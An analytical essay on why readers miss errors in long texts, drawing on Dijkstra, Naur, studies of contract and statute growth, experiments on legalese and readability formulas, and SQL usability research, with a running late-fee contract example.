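Even careful readers make mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of references they have to follow. To work out when a late fee arises, a reader has to follow three references, from the fee to the due date, from the due date to the date of receipt, and from the date of receipt to the definition of a Business Day. A reader who follows each one correctly 95% of the time gets all three right about 86% of the time. With 20 references, that falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used the same formula, *pᴺ*, for the probability that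 a program is correct when each of its *N* components is correct with probability *p*.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they are not. Some readers are better than others. If half of them never make a mistake and the other half get 90% of references right, the average is still 95%, but the chance that a randomly chosen reader gets all 20 right is about 56%. A reader might also notice a mistake when the next clause makes no sense, but tired readers may do worse than 95% towards the end. So the 36% figure illustrates how errors accumulate and is not an estimate for real contracts.

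The theory could fail a fairly simple test. Give one group of readers the terms as they stand and another group a version that lists, under each definition, every clause that uses it. The second version is longer. If hidden links cause the errors, its readers should nevertheless be better at spotting what Saturday opening does. If they are no better, something else is wrong. (Centre-embedding can also overload memory, but that is a problem of local readability, and the supplier's terms mostly avoid it.)

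Green and Blackwell suspect that hidden dependencies cause many of the errors in spreadsheets, though they admit that how much harm these dependencies do is hard to estimate. They offer their vocabulary as an aid to discussion, not as a way of measuring anything. They also warn against replacing every hidden link with a two-way link, because two-way links need updating whenever the text changes, which is a nuisance while someone is still working out a design.

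### Familiar words hide unfamiliar meanings

Gawlik's *MIRFAC* (1963) described a system for programming scientific problems in textbook mathematics and plain English. Gawlik wanted someone who understood the problem but knew nothing about programming to be able to check the program. Dijkstra replied in a letter, *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*, that of course such a person could check it, but "the crucial point is whether he will find the errors".

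Dijkstra was sure that people would not check an English-like program carefully. In conversation, people constantly practise working out what someone means and ignoring the nonsense. Readers who see familiar words will do the same with a program, he thought, and will probably be satisfied once they recognise the problem it is about. English words also take on new meanings in a program, so Dijkstra found the resemblance to English more misleading than helpful.

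The supplier's terms contain a trap of this sort. Under clause 9, the due date of a disputed invoice becomes the date on which the supplier "answers" the dispute, and clause 11 defines answering to include staying silent for 10 Business Days. Most customers who read only clause 9 would think they can wait for a reply, but a customer who is still waiting two months later will owe a late fee.

One way to test Dijkstra's claim would be to give some readers a version of the terms that replaces "answers" with an invented word, such as "zorbs", which they would have to look up. If he was right, readers of the ordinary version should look up the definition less often, feel more confident when questioned about the terms and make more mistakes. If they look it up just as often and do just as well, the familiar word did no harm. Dijkstra had no such data when he wrote "of course he will not find them",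 and his prediction seems too strong, because a shopkeeper who knows what customers usually owe might well notice a strange bill.

### The authors know things that the text leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur wrote that he believed the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain, which he called a theory. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how best to change the program when the world changes. Naur thought documents could never fully convey this theory.

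He based the idea partly on the history of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the full program text, notes on the design and personal advice from group A. Yet in several major cases it proposed changes that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have ruined its design. Members of group A spotted these cases at once and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without group A's help, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

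Naur's example is good evidence that people can study a long document and still miss its point, but weaker evidence that the point could not have been written down. Naur says the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, and group A may have done better only because it had more practice.

The most important knowledge a checker lacks is often the reason for a rule. Suppose that years ago the supplier added clause 8 because some customers paid new invoices and ignored old ones. A reader who knows this will see that the clause was never aimed at disputed invoices and that the July fee is a mistake, but one who doesn't may find the fee and still not know whether the supplier intended it. A written *rationale*, a record of why someone added a rule, might be enough here. Without one, people also hesitate to delete things. Green and Blackwell describe Unix users whose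 folders are full of old settings files that they leave alone in case some program still needs them.

When an AI model writes a specification, perhaps no person has ever understood it in Naur's sense. The reader can ask the model to justify what it wrote, but must then check the justification too.

Naur claimed that it is "strictly impossible" for a new team to recover the theory of a program from its documents alone. This is hard to refute, because he also wrote that a team attempting it might end up with a different theory from the original, so he could have explained away almost any success. Researchers could more easily test a milder version by giving two groups the supplier's terms, with reasons attached for only one group, and asking both which surprising results are mistakes. If the reasons help, documents can carry at least some of the theory. Barn and Clark, who have criticised Naur's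 account, argue that people must be able to state a theory separately from the program, because otherwise they can test it only after they have built the program, which is too late. That is a good reason to want written theories, though it does not prove that they can be complete.

### Dijkstra's case for symbols

Dijkstra made his broadest attack on English in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He opposed a proposal to build machines that people could instruct in their native languages. Supporters thought that users would have less to do if the machine did more of the work of understanding.

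Dijkstra first objected that communicating takes work too, and that a badly chosen way of communicating can make more work for both people and machines, so the total is not a fixed amount to divide between them. He then argued from the history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because mathematicians relied on words and pictures, algebra in the Muslim world died when they went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols, and European mathematics advanced because Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole designed good notations.

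Dijkstra's explanation was that following the few simple rules that come with symbols excludes a great deal of nonsense, a protection ordinary language lacks. He argued that what people call the naturalness of ordinary language is the ease with which they can use it to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

The historical part is weak evidence because he covers some two thousand years in one sentence and considers no other cause. It also concerns experts who were making discoveries, whereas the supplier needs somebody to check a text that already exists. The point about rules is better, but it applies much more directly to contracts and instruction files than to COBOL and SQL. Those languages have strict rules, and a computer will reject a line that breaks them, but contracts and instruction files have no such check. Even a perfect set of rules excludes only some kinds of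 nonsense. A formal specification can be well formed and still charge the late fee to everyone who pays on time.

His opponents have the stronger case on that last problem. Somebody has to decide whether the rules are the ones the supplier wants, and Schwitter and Fuchs observed that the specialists who know often cannot read symbols. Finney (1996) warned in *Mathematical notation in formal specification* that when people promise clients and software engineers that a notation needs "not much mathematics", the word "much" can mean very different things to different people, with disastrous results.

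Dijkstra acknowledged the question of whether a machine that meets its specification is the machine we would like to have. He called it the "pleasantness problem" in *In reply to comments*, a defence of his proposals for teaching programming, and he wanted the specification to act as a firewall between this question and the programmer's work. But someone who can't read the specification can't judge from it whether the machine is the one they want.

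Still, the reply shows only that symbols exclude some necessary readers, not that these readers would find the errors in an English version, which was Dijkstra's original doubt about MIRFAC. If they don't, the English version may be worse than a symbolic one that everybody knows these readers can't read, because the supplier will believe that someone has checked the English.

### English or size?

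Most of these explanations would apply to any large text. Symbolic programs also have interacting rules, distant definitions and authors who have left. Green and Blackwell write that conventional programming languages "are built upon hidden dependencies". Naur did not blame the compiler's decline on the language it was written in.

Dijkstra's work shows how quickly formal texts grow. His 39 lines of code came with 19 typed pages of specifications and proofs. An earlier, less formal treatment had taken seven pages, because he had regarded most of the theorems as obvious. He enjoyed the longer version, found it more convincing, and accepted it as a sort of law of nature that documentation would be about ten times as long as the code. But he also wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that how well people can read a text depends very much on its size. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis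 argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proving real programs correct is hard to justify, because the programs keep changing and often need very complicated specifications. Computers can now check very long proofs, so the labour of proof is less of an obstacle than it was, but a person still has to read a complicated specification.

Only the explanation about familiar words is specific to English-like text. If it is right, resemblance to English aggravates problems that people would have in any notation, because it leads people to overlook them.

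English may also do harm indirectly, by leading people to write longer texts. Dijkstra conjectured that the length of a 100,000-line program depends less on the task than on how much formal text the programmer thinks he can manage. If he was right, and if English wording makes people overestimate how much they can manage, they will write longer texts. An experiment that compared texts of equal length would miss this effect.

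To separate the other effects, researchers would need to write the same rules in English-like and symbolic form, at 2, 20 and 200 clauses, and plant the same errors in both. The readers would have to know both notations equally well, or the results would mostly measure who had learned the symbols. If the share of errors they find falls at the same rate in both versions, size is the cause, while a faster fall in the English-like version would mean that its form adds to the problem. A third group, without training, would read only the English-like version, to test whether letting more people read a text makes up for the errors they miss.

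If checking each pair of clauses took ten seconds, each reader would need about 55 hours for the 200-clause version. That may be one reason researchers mostly test people on short texts.

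## Text measurements and reading experiments on contracts and statutes

Researchers have measured how fast whole legal texts grow by using computers to count their words and cross-references. They have also tested which sentences people struggle with, using short extracts because a country's statutes are too long for participants to read in full.

### How fast contracts and statutes grow

A merger agreement sets the price one company pays for another, how the two sides divide the risks, and when either can withdraw. Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, measured 564 of these agreements from 1994 to 2014. Their average length rose from 16,994 words to 44,730, or from about 35 single-spaced pages to 88. The sample included only all-cash purchases of American public companies outside heavily regulated industries, so a shift towards more complicated kinds of deal can't explain the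 growth. If the average clause stayed the same length, the average agreement in 2014 contained about seven times as many pairs of clauses as in 1994.

To find out whether lawyers were adding rules or padding, Coates compared 50 early agreements with 50 late ones. He found that 36 kinds of section appeared only in the late group and one only in the early group. Lawyers made many of the additions in response to events. Promises about how a company controls what it tells investors appeared in none of the early agreements and 83% of the late ones, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on those controls. Promises about bribery rose from 3% to 38% of agreements as prosecutions increased.

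Sections that were new or much more common made up about a fifth of the words in the late agreements. Coates treats this as the minimum share that real changes in content could account for, so a good deal of the text could still be padding. Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns, who compared 12,000 merger agreements with the ones they were probably drafted from, thought most of the editing was cosmetic. Coates objects that their method seems to give a changed comma the same weight as a new clause.

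Even additions with real content may have little effect. Merger agreements already contained a general promise that the company being bought obeys the law, and Coates thinks the narrower promises about disclosure and bribery would probably not change what happens if someone discovers a breach. Readers still have more to check, because they have to work out whether two promises covering the same conduct are consistent.

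Statutes have grown more slowly, from a much larger base. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, counted the words and cross-references in the federal statutes of the United States and Germany. Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Law Over Time*, added regulations, the rules that government agencies issue under powers statutes give them. The last column below shows their cross-reference counts divided by their word counts.

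| Federal texts | Period | Words (millions) | Cross-references | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 1994–2018 | 14.0 to 21.2 | 58,000 to 88,600 | 4.1 to 4.2 |
| German statutes | 1994–2018 | 4.5 to 7.4 | 76,900 to 139,100 | 17.1 to 18.8 |
| US regulations | 1998–2019 | 43.9 to 84.3 | 134,600 to 348,400 | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| German regulations | 1998–2019 | 3.9 to 5.4 | 33,500 to 47,100 | 8.6 to 8.7 |

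An average page of US statute has only slightly more references than it did in 1994, but the number of pages has grown by half. References grew much faster than words only in US regulations. Katz and colleagues argue that the law has become harder to navigate in both the United States and Germany, because readers more often have to combine information from several places to understand one rule.

Reference counts can overstate this difficulty. Coupette and colleagues found that most sections receive few references or none, while a small number receive hundreds. Readers who follow references therefore keep arriving at the same sections, and navigation gets harder more slowly than you would expect from the totals. In 2019 about 45% of US sections had no references to or from other sections, which fits the idea that most pairs of rules don't affect each other.

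The counts also leave out a lot, because they include only explicit, standard-form references to numbered sections. In the supplier's terms, the phrase "Business Day" in clause 11 would not count, although its meaning depends on clause 1. Green and Blackwell worried about hidden dependencies like this one, and these studies don't show whether hidden dependencies grew faster or slower than visible ones.

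### Wording that outlasts its meaning

Lawyers usually draft a contract by starting from an older one. This saves time, but it can preserve a clause after people have forgotten its purpose.

Choi, Gulati and Scott studied an example in government bonds, and Coates summarises their findings. Many of these bonds contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "with equal step"), which says that the debt ranks equally with the government's other debts. Suppose a government owes $100 to each of two groups of lenders but has only $100. The clause could mean only that no law may rank one group below the other, or it could mean that the government may not pay one group in full and the other nothing. The second reading would give a lender far more power.

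The clause's wording varied between bonds. After two prominent court decisions, new bonds converged on one of the existing versions. If the differences had mattered to the parties, their lawyers should have rewritten each version to preserve its meaning. Choi and colleagues concluded that the variations had lost their meaning over two centuries of copying, as untrained junior lawyers who did not know the clause's purpose made small changes to it.

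The convergence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because borrowers and lenders who once wanted different things might all have wanted the same protection after seeing what a court could do. Still, if the explanation is right, specialist lawyers handling large sums were copying a clause that none of them could have explained. Naur would have said that they had lost the theory of the text.

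People get few chances to discover such a problem in a contract. The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* cites estimates that at most 9% of contracts lead to a dispute and fewer than 0.1% to litigation. A faulty clause may have no effect until somebody relies on it, unlike a faulty billing program, which produces wrong bills every month.

### Centre-embedding

A centre-embedded version of the late-fee rule could put one clause inside another, and a third inside that:

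> The Customer, if an invoice (other than an invoice that a payment plan covers) remains unpaid 30 days after its due date, must pay the Supplier a late fee of $25.

After "The Customer", the reader has to wait 20 words to find out what the customer must do. Within those 20 words, "an invoice" has its own wait of nine words before "remains". By the middle of the brackets, the reader is keeping track of two unfinished clauses while reading a third. An unpacked version lets the reader finish one thought before starting the next:

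> The Customer must pay the Supplier a late fee of $25 if an invoice remains unpaid 30 days after its due date. This does not apply to an invoice that a payment plan covers.

Eric Martínez, a lawyer who became a cognitive scientist at MIT, worked with Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson to study how legal language affects readers. Their *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022) first compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, using about 10 million words in all. About 3.5 million of those words came from contracts, according to MIT News. The contracts had much higher rates of centre-embedding, rare jargon, passive verbs and unusual capital letters than the other texts.

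The researchers then ran two experiments in which 184 people read contract extracts with or without these features. People, including experienced readers, understood and remembered less of the extracts that had them. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reported that non-lawyers typically recalled about 38% of a legal version and 45% to 50% of a plain one. According to Trafton's *Objection*, centre-embedding had the largest effect, though jargon also contributed.

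*What did I sign?* reports an experiment with a similar result, in which centre-embedding hurt recall more than passive verbs did. People with more language experience understood the contracts better overall, but the legal wording reduced their understanding as much as everyone else's.

The title of the 2022 paper attributes the difficulty of legal language to poor writing rather than to difficult legal ideas. The experiments support the first claim, because people did better with plain versions that had the same content. The second claim is too strong, because the experiments can't show how much of the remaining difficulty came from the ideas. Readers still failed to recall at least half of the plain versions, though they would forget some of any text.

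### Whether lawyers do worse too

Even lawyers, who have practice reading legalese, recalled less of it than of plain English. In 2023, the same researchers gave more than 100 lawyers the same tasks. MIT News reported that the lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal versions and just over 50% of the plain ones. They remembered about as much of the legalese as non-lawyers did of the plain English.

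A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated both kinds of extract. They thought the plain versions were better written, more likely to win a client's agreement and equally enforceable. The researchers had considered five possible reasons why lawyers write legalese: they forget how hard it is for others to read, they copy old contracts, they want to impress colleagues, they want to protect their fees, or the law is too complicated for plain words. The researchers concluded that only copying was consistent with the results.

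Kenneth Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, has criticised all three of the group's main studies on his website. He sells training and is developing contract templates, so he has a financial interest in how people draft, but he dislikes legalese at least as much as the researchers do.

Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know* complains that anyone who works with contracts already knew what the 2022 study found, and that comparing contracts with newspapers can show only that contracts are worse. The complaint about newspapers is fair. Contracts have to do things that newspapers don't, and a word count can't show how much of the difference drafters could avoid. But the experiments avoid this problem because they compared two versions of the same content, and drafting experience alone doesn't show that centre-embedding hinders readers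 more than passive verbs do.

Adams also calls the researchers' sample rewrite "still a mess" because it fixes only one of the original's faults. That makes it a poor model for drafters, but experimenters change one feature at a time to find out which one matters. If anything, a skilled rewrite might have helped readers more.

Adams raises stronger objections to the lawyer study in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. One of the study's legal extracts contained the words *scienter*, *inter se* and *hereinbefore*. Adams searched the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days and found these words in 13, 21 and 201 contracts, while *hereunder* appeared in more than 9,000. He was judging from the one pair of extracts printed in the article. If the others were similar, lawyers may have preferred the plain versions partly because the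 legal versions exaggerated the language of real contracts. This casts more doubt on the ratings than on the finding about centre-embedding, which doesn't depend on rare words.

He is also right that the study did not properly test whether lawyers forget how hard legalese is for non-lawyers. The researchers reasoned that if this were the explanation, lawyers would have recalled both versions equally well. But a lawyer can find legalese a little harder than plain English and still badly underestimate how hard non-lawyers find it. Asking the lawyers to predict non-lawyers' scores would have been a better test.

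The question about enforceability annoyed Adams because two extracts that mean the same thing must be equally enforceable, whatever a poll finds. He is right about the law. The answers are still useful because lawyers who wrongly believed plain contracts were risky would have a good reason to avoid them, and these lawyers, on average, didn't believe that. Adams adds that averages hide the traditionalists, and that he has met plenty of them. This is a reason not to say that lawyers in general want plain English, but it doesn't cast doubt on the average difference in recall.

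Adams's most important objection for anyone checking a contract is that the extracts seem to have left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which cause disputes because people disagree about what they mean. He acknowledges that the researchers could not have included them, since nobody could be sure that a plain version meant the same thing. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about wording like the *pari passu* clause, where a reader can follow every word and still not know what the government has promised.

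### Why people without legal training write legalese

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, asked where centre-embedding comes from. They had 200 laypeople each write eight short texts about crimes such as arson and drunk driving. Participants wrote some texts as a lawmaker banning the crime and others as a writer telling a story about someone who commits it. Half the time they had all the details from the start, and otherwise they had to add more details after writing a draft.

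About 48% of the sentences in the laws were centre-embedded, compared with 6% in the stories. Revising a draft made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 80 people either wrote a law or played a tour guide writing an unofficial description of a law to warn foreign visitors. Centre-embedded sentences made up 55% of the sentences in the laws and 26% of those in the descriptions.

The researchers proposed that people use unusual sentence structures to signal that a text has the power to change things, much as a magic spell might rhyme. Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* offers two other explanations, one of which is that laws are a more constrained kind of writing than stories or explanations. The second experiment weakens this explanation, because the descriptions covered the same sort of content as the laws and the gap was smaller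 but still large. But some of the remaining gap may arise because a friendly warning to tourists can leave out precision that a law needs.

Adams thinks it much more likely that participants had seen a lot of turgid legal prose and imitated it. The experiments can't rule this out, because both explanations predict that people will write strangely when told to write a law. Researchers could ask people to write binding rules for something with no legal style to copy, such as a new playground game. If people centre-embed there too, imitation is less likely to be the cause.

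The result about revision also doesn't rule out harm from repeated editing by different people, because each participant revised only their own paragraph, once, minutes after writing it. Many people edit merger agreements over decades, and Coates points out that adding a qualification to an existing sentence is often quicker than writing a new one. The agreements he studied did become more complex by a measure that depends on sentence length.

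Adams has also suggested that individual lawyers' views may hardly matter, because organisations resist changing the documents they copy from. This would explain how lawyers could prefer plain contracts and still write them in legalese. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment on individuals could test it, and it doesn't affect whether the wording harms readers.

### What Flesch scores measure and miss

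Coates's measure of complexity was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula that researchers developed for US Navy technical manuals:

```
grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences)
      + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words)
      − 15.59
```

The result is meant to match a year of American schooling. Clause 9 of the supplier's terms, about disputed invoices, is a single sentence of 19 words and 28 syllables. It gets a grade of 9.2, so an average 15-year-old should be able to read it. The merger agreements rose from about grade 20 to grade 30, far beyond the last year of school. If their words stayed the same length, this rise means the average sentence gained about 26 words.

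A related score, Flesch Reading Ease, uses the same two averages with different weights:

```
ease = 206.835
     − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences)
     − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)
```

Most texts score between 0 and 100, with higher scores for easier texts. Clause 9 scores about 63. According to Coates, the merger agreements averaged 3, and consumer software licences scored about 33.

Both formulas measure only the length of words and sentences. If someone changes "answers" to "ignores" in clause 9, the due date becomes the date on which the supplier ignores the dispute. This makes no sense, but the scores are exactly the same. The formulas also can't detect centre-embedding directly. The late-fee sentence could use its 31 words in an easier order:

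> The Customer must pay the Supplier a $25 late fee if an invoice remains unpaid 30 days after its due date, unless a payment plan covers the invoice.

This version gets the same grade as the centre-embedded one. The two-sentence version gets a grade about six lower because its sentences are shorter. A drafter can therefore improve the score by adding full stops, whether or not they help the reader.

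A bigger problem for long texts is that both formulas use averages. A contract with 200 clauses gets the same score as one with 20 if the sentences are similar in length, and shuffling the clauses doesn't change the score. Coates distinguishes linguistic complexity, which the formula measures, from legal complexity, which depends on how many facts and rules a court would have to consider. A long sentence can be legally simpler than a short one. Researchers have nevertheless applied Flesch scores to the instruction files of AI agents, where the same limits apply.

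Making a text longer can help people read it. In *Beyond Readability*, an experiment with medical documents, researchers rewrote a doctor's visit notes to make them more coherent, which increased their length from 326 words to 1,219. People remembered more of the longer version. The same kind of rewriting helped less with a document about a clinical trial. The median reader recalled 10.5 points instead of 9, but made just as many errors.

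### Short extracts and long documents

Sentence style and document length can change separately. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, analysed every law that Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 and found that they stayed full of difficult structures despite decades of official efforts to promote plain language. US statutes grew by half in the last part of that period, so their growth didn't depend on a change in style. Coates describes a study by Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor which found that consumer software licences grew by about 3.5% a year from 2003 to 2010 without becoming linguistically more complex.

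The experiments show that bad sentences make even a short extract harder to understand. They don't show what happens when a reader has to connect sentences that are 50 pages apart. The 2022 study's sample passage illustrates the difference. In the original, a company must reduce an employee's severance pay if certain payments "would be subject to excise tax", but a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" in brackets interrupts the condition. The rewrite gives the definition its own sentences. Both versions still mention payments under Section 3(a), and a reader of either would have to look up what those were.

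Adams's best point is probably a related one about definitions. Drafters often define a term in brackets where they first need it. Adams considers this useful and thinks it would be "preposterous" to give it up merely because the brackets interrupt a sentence. The experiments show that such interruptions make sentences harder to understand, but if the definition is moved elsewhere, someone who meets the term later has to know where to look. That is easy in a three-sentence extract, but in a merger agreement the definition could be 60 pages away. Coates found that agreements increasingly collected their definitions in one section, which makes them easier to find but puts most of them a long way from where they apply.

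To find out whether plain wording makes contracts easier to check, researchers would have to test people on whole contracts. They could write a long contract in legal and plain versions and plant two kinds of error in each. Readers could spot the first kind, such as a missing "not", within a single sentence. They could find the second only by comparing two distant clauses. Plain wording should help readers find the first kind. It might also help with the second by saving them time and effort, but they would still have to work out which clauses to compare. Martínez and colleagues planted neither kind of error in their experiments. The official rewriting of tax law changed the style of whole statutes, but it was not a controlled experiment.

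A reading experiment on contracts would need to pay people to read properly. In *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?*, researchers showed people a 28-page bank contract and timed how long they kept it on the screen. The average was 2 minutes 22 seconds, or 37 seconds with extreme cases excluded. Even the longer time is only enough to read about 710 words at a normal pace, and the clause being studied had more than 1,500.

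## Experiments with readers of SQL and specification languages

An SQL query or a formal specification has an exact meaning, so researchers can grade a reader's answers about it more easily than answers about a contract. Since the 1970s they have used such texts to test whether people do better with English keywords than with symbols, and whether dividing a complicated text into named steps helps. But most of the experiments had people write short queries, whereas an auditor has to read long texts that someone else wrote.

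### English keywords against symbols

In 1975 Phyllis Reisner of IBM, working with Boyce and Chamberlin, compared SEQUEL with its predecessor SQUARE, which Boyce, Chamberlin and colleagues (1973), in *Specifying Queries as Relational Expressions*, had described as mimicking how people get information from tables. In SQUARE, the position of a word determines what it does. A query for the names of employees in department 50 looks roughly like this:

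```
    EMP   (50)
NAME   DNO
```

The table is in the middle, with the column to return as a subscript on its left and the column to test as a subscript on its right. The SEQUEL version labels the same three parts with English words:

```
SELECT NAME
FROM EMP
WHERE DNO = 50
```

The participants learned a language and then wrote queries in it. According to Jarke and Vassiliou's *Choosing a Database Query Language* (1984), programmers did better than non-programmers, and beginners did better with SEQUEL than with SQUARE.

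The two languages had much the same ideas behind them, so this is close to a test of wording alone. But the keywords SELECT, FROM and WHERE also label the parts of the query, which SQUARE's users had to recognise by position. Three invented words would have labelled them just as well, so the experiment can't show whether beginners benefited from the English or from the labels.

Chamberlin, Astrahan and colleagues (1976) reported in *SEQUEL 2* that IBM's tests on undergraduates had identified several features that were hard to learn, and that the team had changed the language as a result.

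Several of the experiments that Jarke and Vassiliou summarise compared SQL with systems that accepted questions in natural language. Natural language did not clearly make people more accurate, although it sometimes saved them work. Shneiderman found that people using it asked more questions that the database could not answer. For example, a clerk at the supplier might ask which customers are annoyed about their late fees. Someone writing the question in SQL would have to name a column, and would discover that there isn't one. Small and Weldon found that people worked faster in SQL, while Turner and colleagues found about equal error rates. In a field study by Jarke and colleagues, people succeeded more often with SQL but needed less effort with natural language.

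### Nested queries and named steps

Keywords do little to show how the parts of a complicated query fit together. Suppose the supplier wants to list the customers whose overdue debt is above average. One way is to put queries inside other queries, which programmers call nesting:

```
SELECT customer
FROM (SELECT customer, SUM(balance_due) AS owed
      FROM invoices
      WHERE days_overdue > 30
      GROUP BY customer) AS a
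WHERE owed > (SELECT AVG(owed)
              FROM (SELECT customer, SUM(balance_due) AS owed
                    FROM invoices
                    WHERE days_overdue > 30
                    GROUP BY customer) AS b);
```

GROUP BY gathers each customer's invoices together so that SUM can add them up. A reader has to start with the innermost query and work outwards, and has to notice that the same calculation appears twice. SQL also lets the writer name each step with the keyword WITH:

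```
WITH late_totals AS (
    SELECT customer, SUM(balance_due) AS owed
    FROM invoices
    WHERE days_overdue > 30
    GROUP BY customer
),
average_debt AS (
    SELECT AVG(owed) AS average_owed
    FROM late_totals
)
SELECT customer
FROM late_totals, average_debt
WHERE owed > average_owed;
```

Both versions give the same answer. Suppose Ames owes $100 on an invoice 40 days overdue, Baker owes $300 at 70 days and Cole owes $200 at 40 days. The average is $200, so only Baker is on the list. Now suppose the supplier decides to ignore debts less than 60 days old, and someone changes the second 30 in the nested version but misses the first. The average becomes $300, because it now includes only Baker, and nobody owes more than that. The list is empty, and a reader has to compare two almost identical passages to see why. This mistake can't happen in the named version because 30 appears only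 once.

Naming also has a drawback, because someone who reads only the last three lines has to trust that "late_totals" describes what the first step does, as a reader of the COBOL program had to trust the name FIND-DAYS-OVERDUE.

Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, compared SQL with TABLET, a more *procedural* language, meaning that the writer sets out the operations in order. They kept features unrelated to procedure the same in both languages.

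They also measured how procedural each language was. Part of their measure divides the number of operations in a query by the number of orders in which the writer can put them. For three operations, the result is 3 if only one order is allowed and 0.5 if all six are. Adding a similar ratio for variables gave TABLET a score of 14 and SQL 3.5.

Programmers and non-programmers learned either SQL or TABLET and wrote queries in it. Welty and Stemple tested them right after the lessons and again three weeks later. On easy problems, scores did not differ significantly between the two languages. On hard problems, people did better with TABLET, but for experienced participants the difference was significant only in the second test. The later result may matter for auditing, because people who check a program or specification often return to it after weeks away.

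SQUARE and SEQUEL differed mainly in how they expressed the same operations, and beginners did better with SEQUEL's keywords. The main difference between SQL and TABLET was how they arranged the operations, which affected how people did on hard queries. This second result fits cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began developing in the 1980s. The theory holds that an awkward presentation does more harm when the problem already takes up most of a person's working memory. The two experiments used different people and problems, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Welty and Stemple also seem to have relied on judgement to decide which problems were hard, which makes their result difficult to repeat with new problems.

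### What happened when SQL had variables

Davulcu, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Possible Positive Effect of Imperative Constructs* (2023), suspected that students found WITH awkward. They let people write named steps in a form familiar from other programming languages:

```
late_totals = (SELECT customer, SUM(balance_due) AS owed
               FROM invoices
               WHERE days_overdue > 30
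               GROUP BY customer);
```

A program can turn such lines into WITH clauses by changing a few symbols, so they add only a more familiar way of writing SQL.

The participants were 24 students who had passed a database course. Each wrote two long queries, one in standard SQL and one with variables, and half wrote the query with variables first. One task was to find an insurer's unprofitable customers by calculating three quantities and comparing each with a threshold. The researchers thought even experienced SQL developers might need 20 to 30 minutes for it.

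The 24 students took an average of 58 minutes with standard SQL and 30 minutes with variables, and all but one were faster with variables. In standard SQL, none of them used WITH, and most wrote a query for each step and pasted it into a larger one. Half of the students visibly struggled with subqueries, for instance because they didn't know which parts belonged after FROM and which after WHERE.

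Halving the time is a large effect for such a small change in notation. However, the instructions described each task as a series of steps, which suits a notation for writing steps. The students had also just practised with variables, whereas they had seen WITH in an earlier course and may have forgotten it. Some of the benefit may have come from a reminder that queries can be broken up. Teaching the comparison group to use WITH for the same 15 minutes would have shown how much. Still, people who want checkable queries may not care much whether the students needed a better notation or a reminder.

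### Writing a query and reading one

Jarke and Vassiliou list 19 experiments on query languages. They name comprehension as a task in only one and debugging, the task closest to finding planted errors, in only one other. Neither experiment tested SQL's wording. They also warn that many of the 19 were not controlled experiments with statistically sound results, and that researchers had repeated very few.

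Writing queries and reading them cause different difficulties. Many writers get the syntax wrong. According to Davulcu and colleagues, Ahadi and colleagues studied more than 160,000 snapshots of queries by over 2,000 students and found that about 54% of the faulty queries contained syntax errors. In Welty (1985), *Correcting User Errors in SQL*, 40 people whose errors of certain kinds were corrected did 26% better than 39 people without this help. An auditor rarely sees syntax errors, because the computer has already rejected the queries that contain them. The remaining faults are in queries that run but give the wrong answer.

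A notation can also slow writers down and still help readers. Davulcu and colleagues describe two experiments that compared spelling out each pass through a list with using a more compact form that leaves the repetition to the language. In Uesbeck and colleagues' experiment, 58 people took longer to write C++ programs with the compact form, but in Mehlhorn and Hanenberg's, 20 people were quicker to read Java code and work out its result when it used that form. The languages and tasks differed, so the contrast proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that the students who wrote faster with variables would also have found more errors.

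Davulcu and colleagues considered testing readers but decided against it, partly because it is hard to say when a reader has understood a query, and partly because they expected variables to help readers only slightly. They thought variables would mainly help people who had to rewrite or replace parts of a query.

### Diagrams instead of SQL text

In *QUERYVIS* (2020), Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues tested whether people understand a query better from an automatically generated diagram than from its text.

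One source of difficulty in SQL is that it has no direct way to say "every". To find the customers who have paid every invoice, the supplier has to ask for customers for whom no unpaid invoice exists:

```
SELECT name
FROM customers
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT *
                  FROM invoices
                  WHERE invoices.customer = customers.name
                    AND NOT paid);
```

A more complicated condition can need several layers of NOT EXISTS. Leventidis and colleagues drew queries as diagrams, with tables as boxes, arrows between related columns and a border around a group of tables to mark "none" or "every". The arrows also show the order in which to read the boxes. The researchers compared a simple query with a nested one whose English description was about as long. The nested query needed 167% more words of SQL, but its diagram had only 13% more parts.

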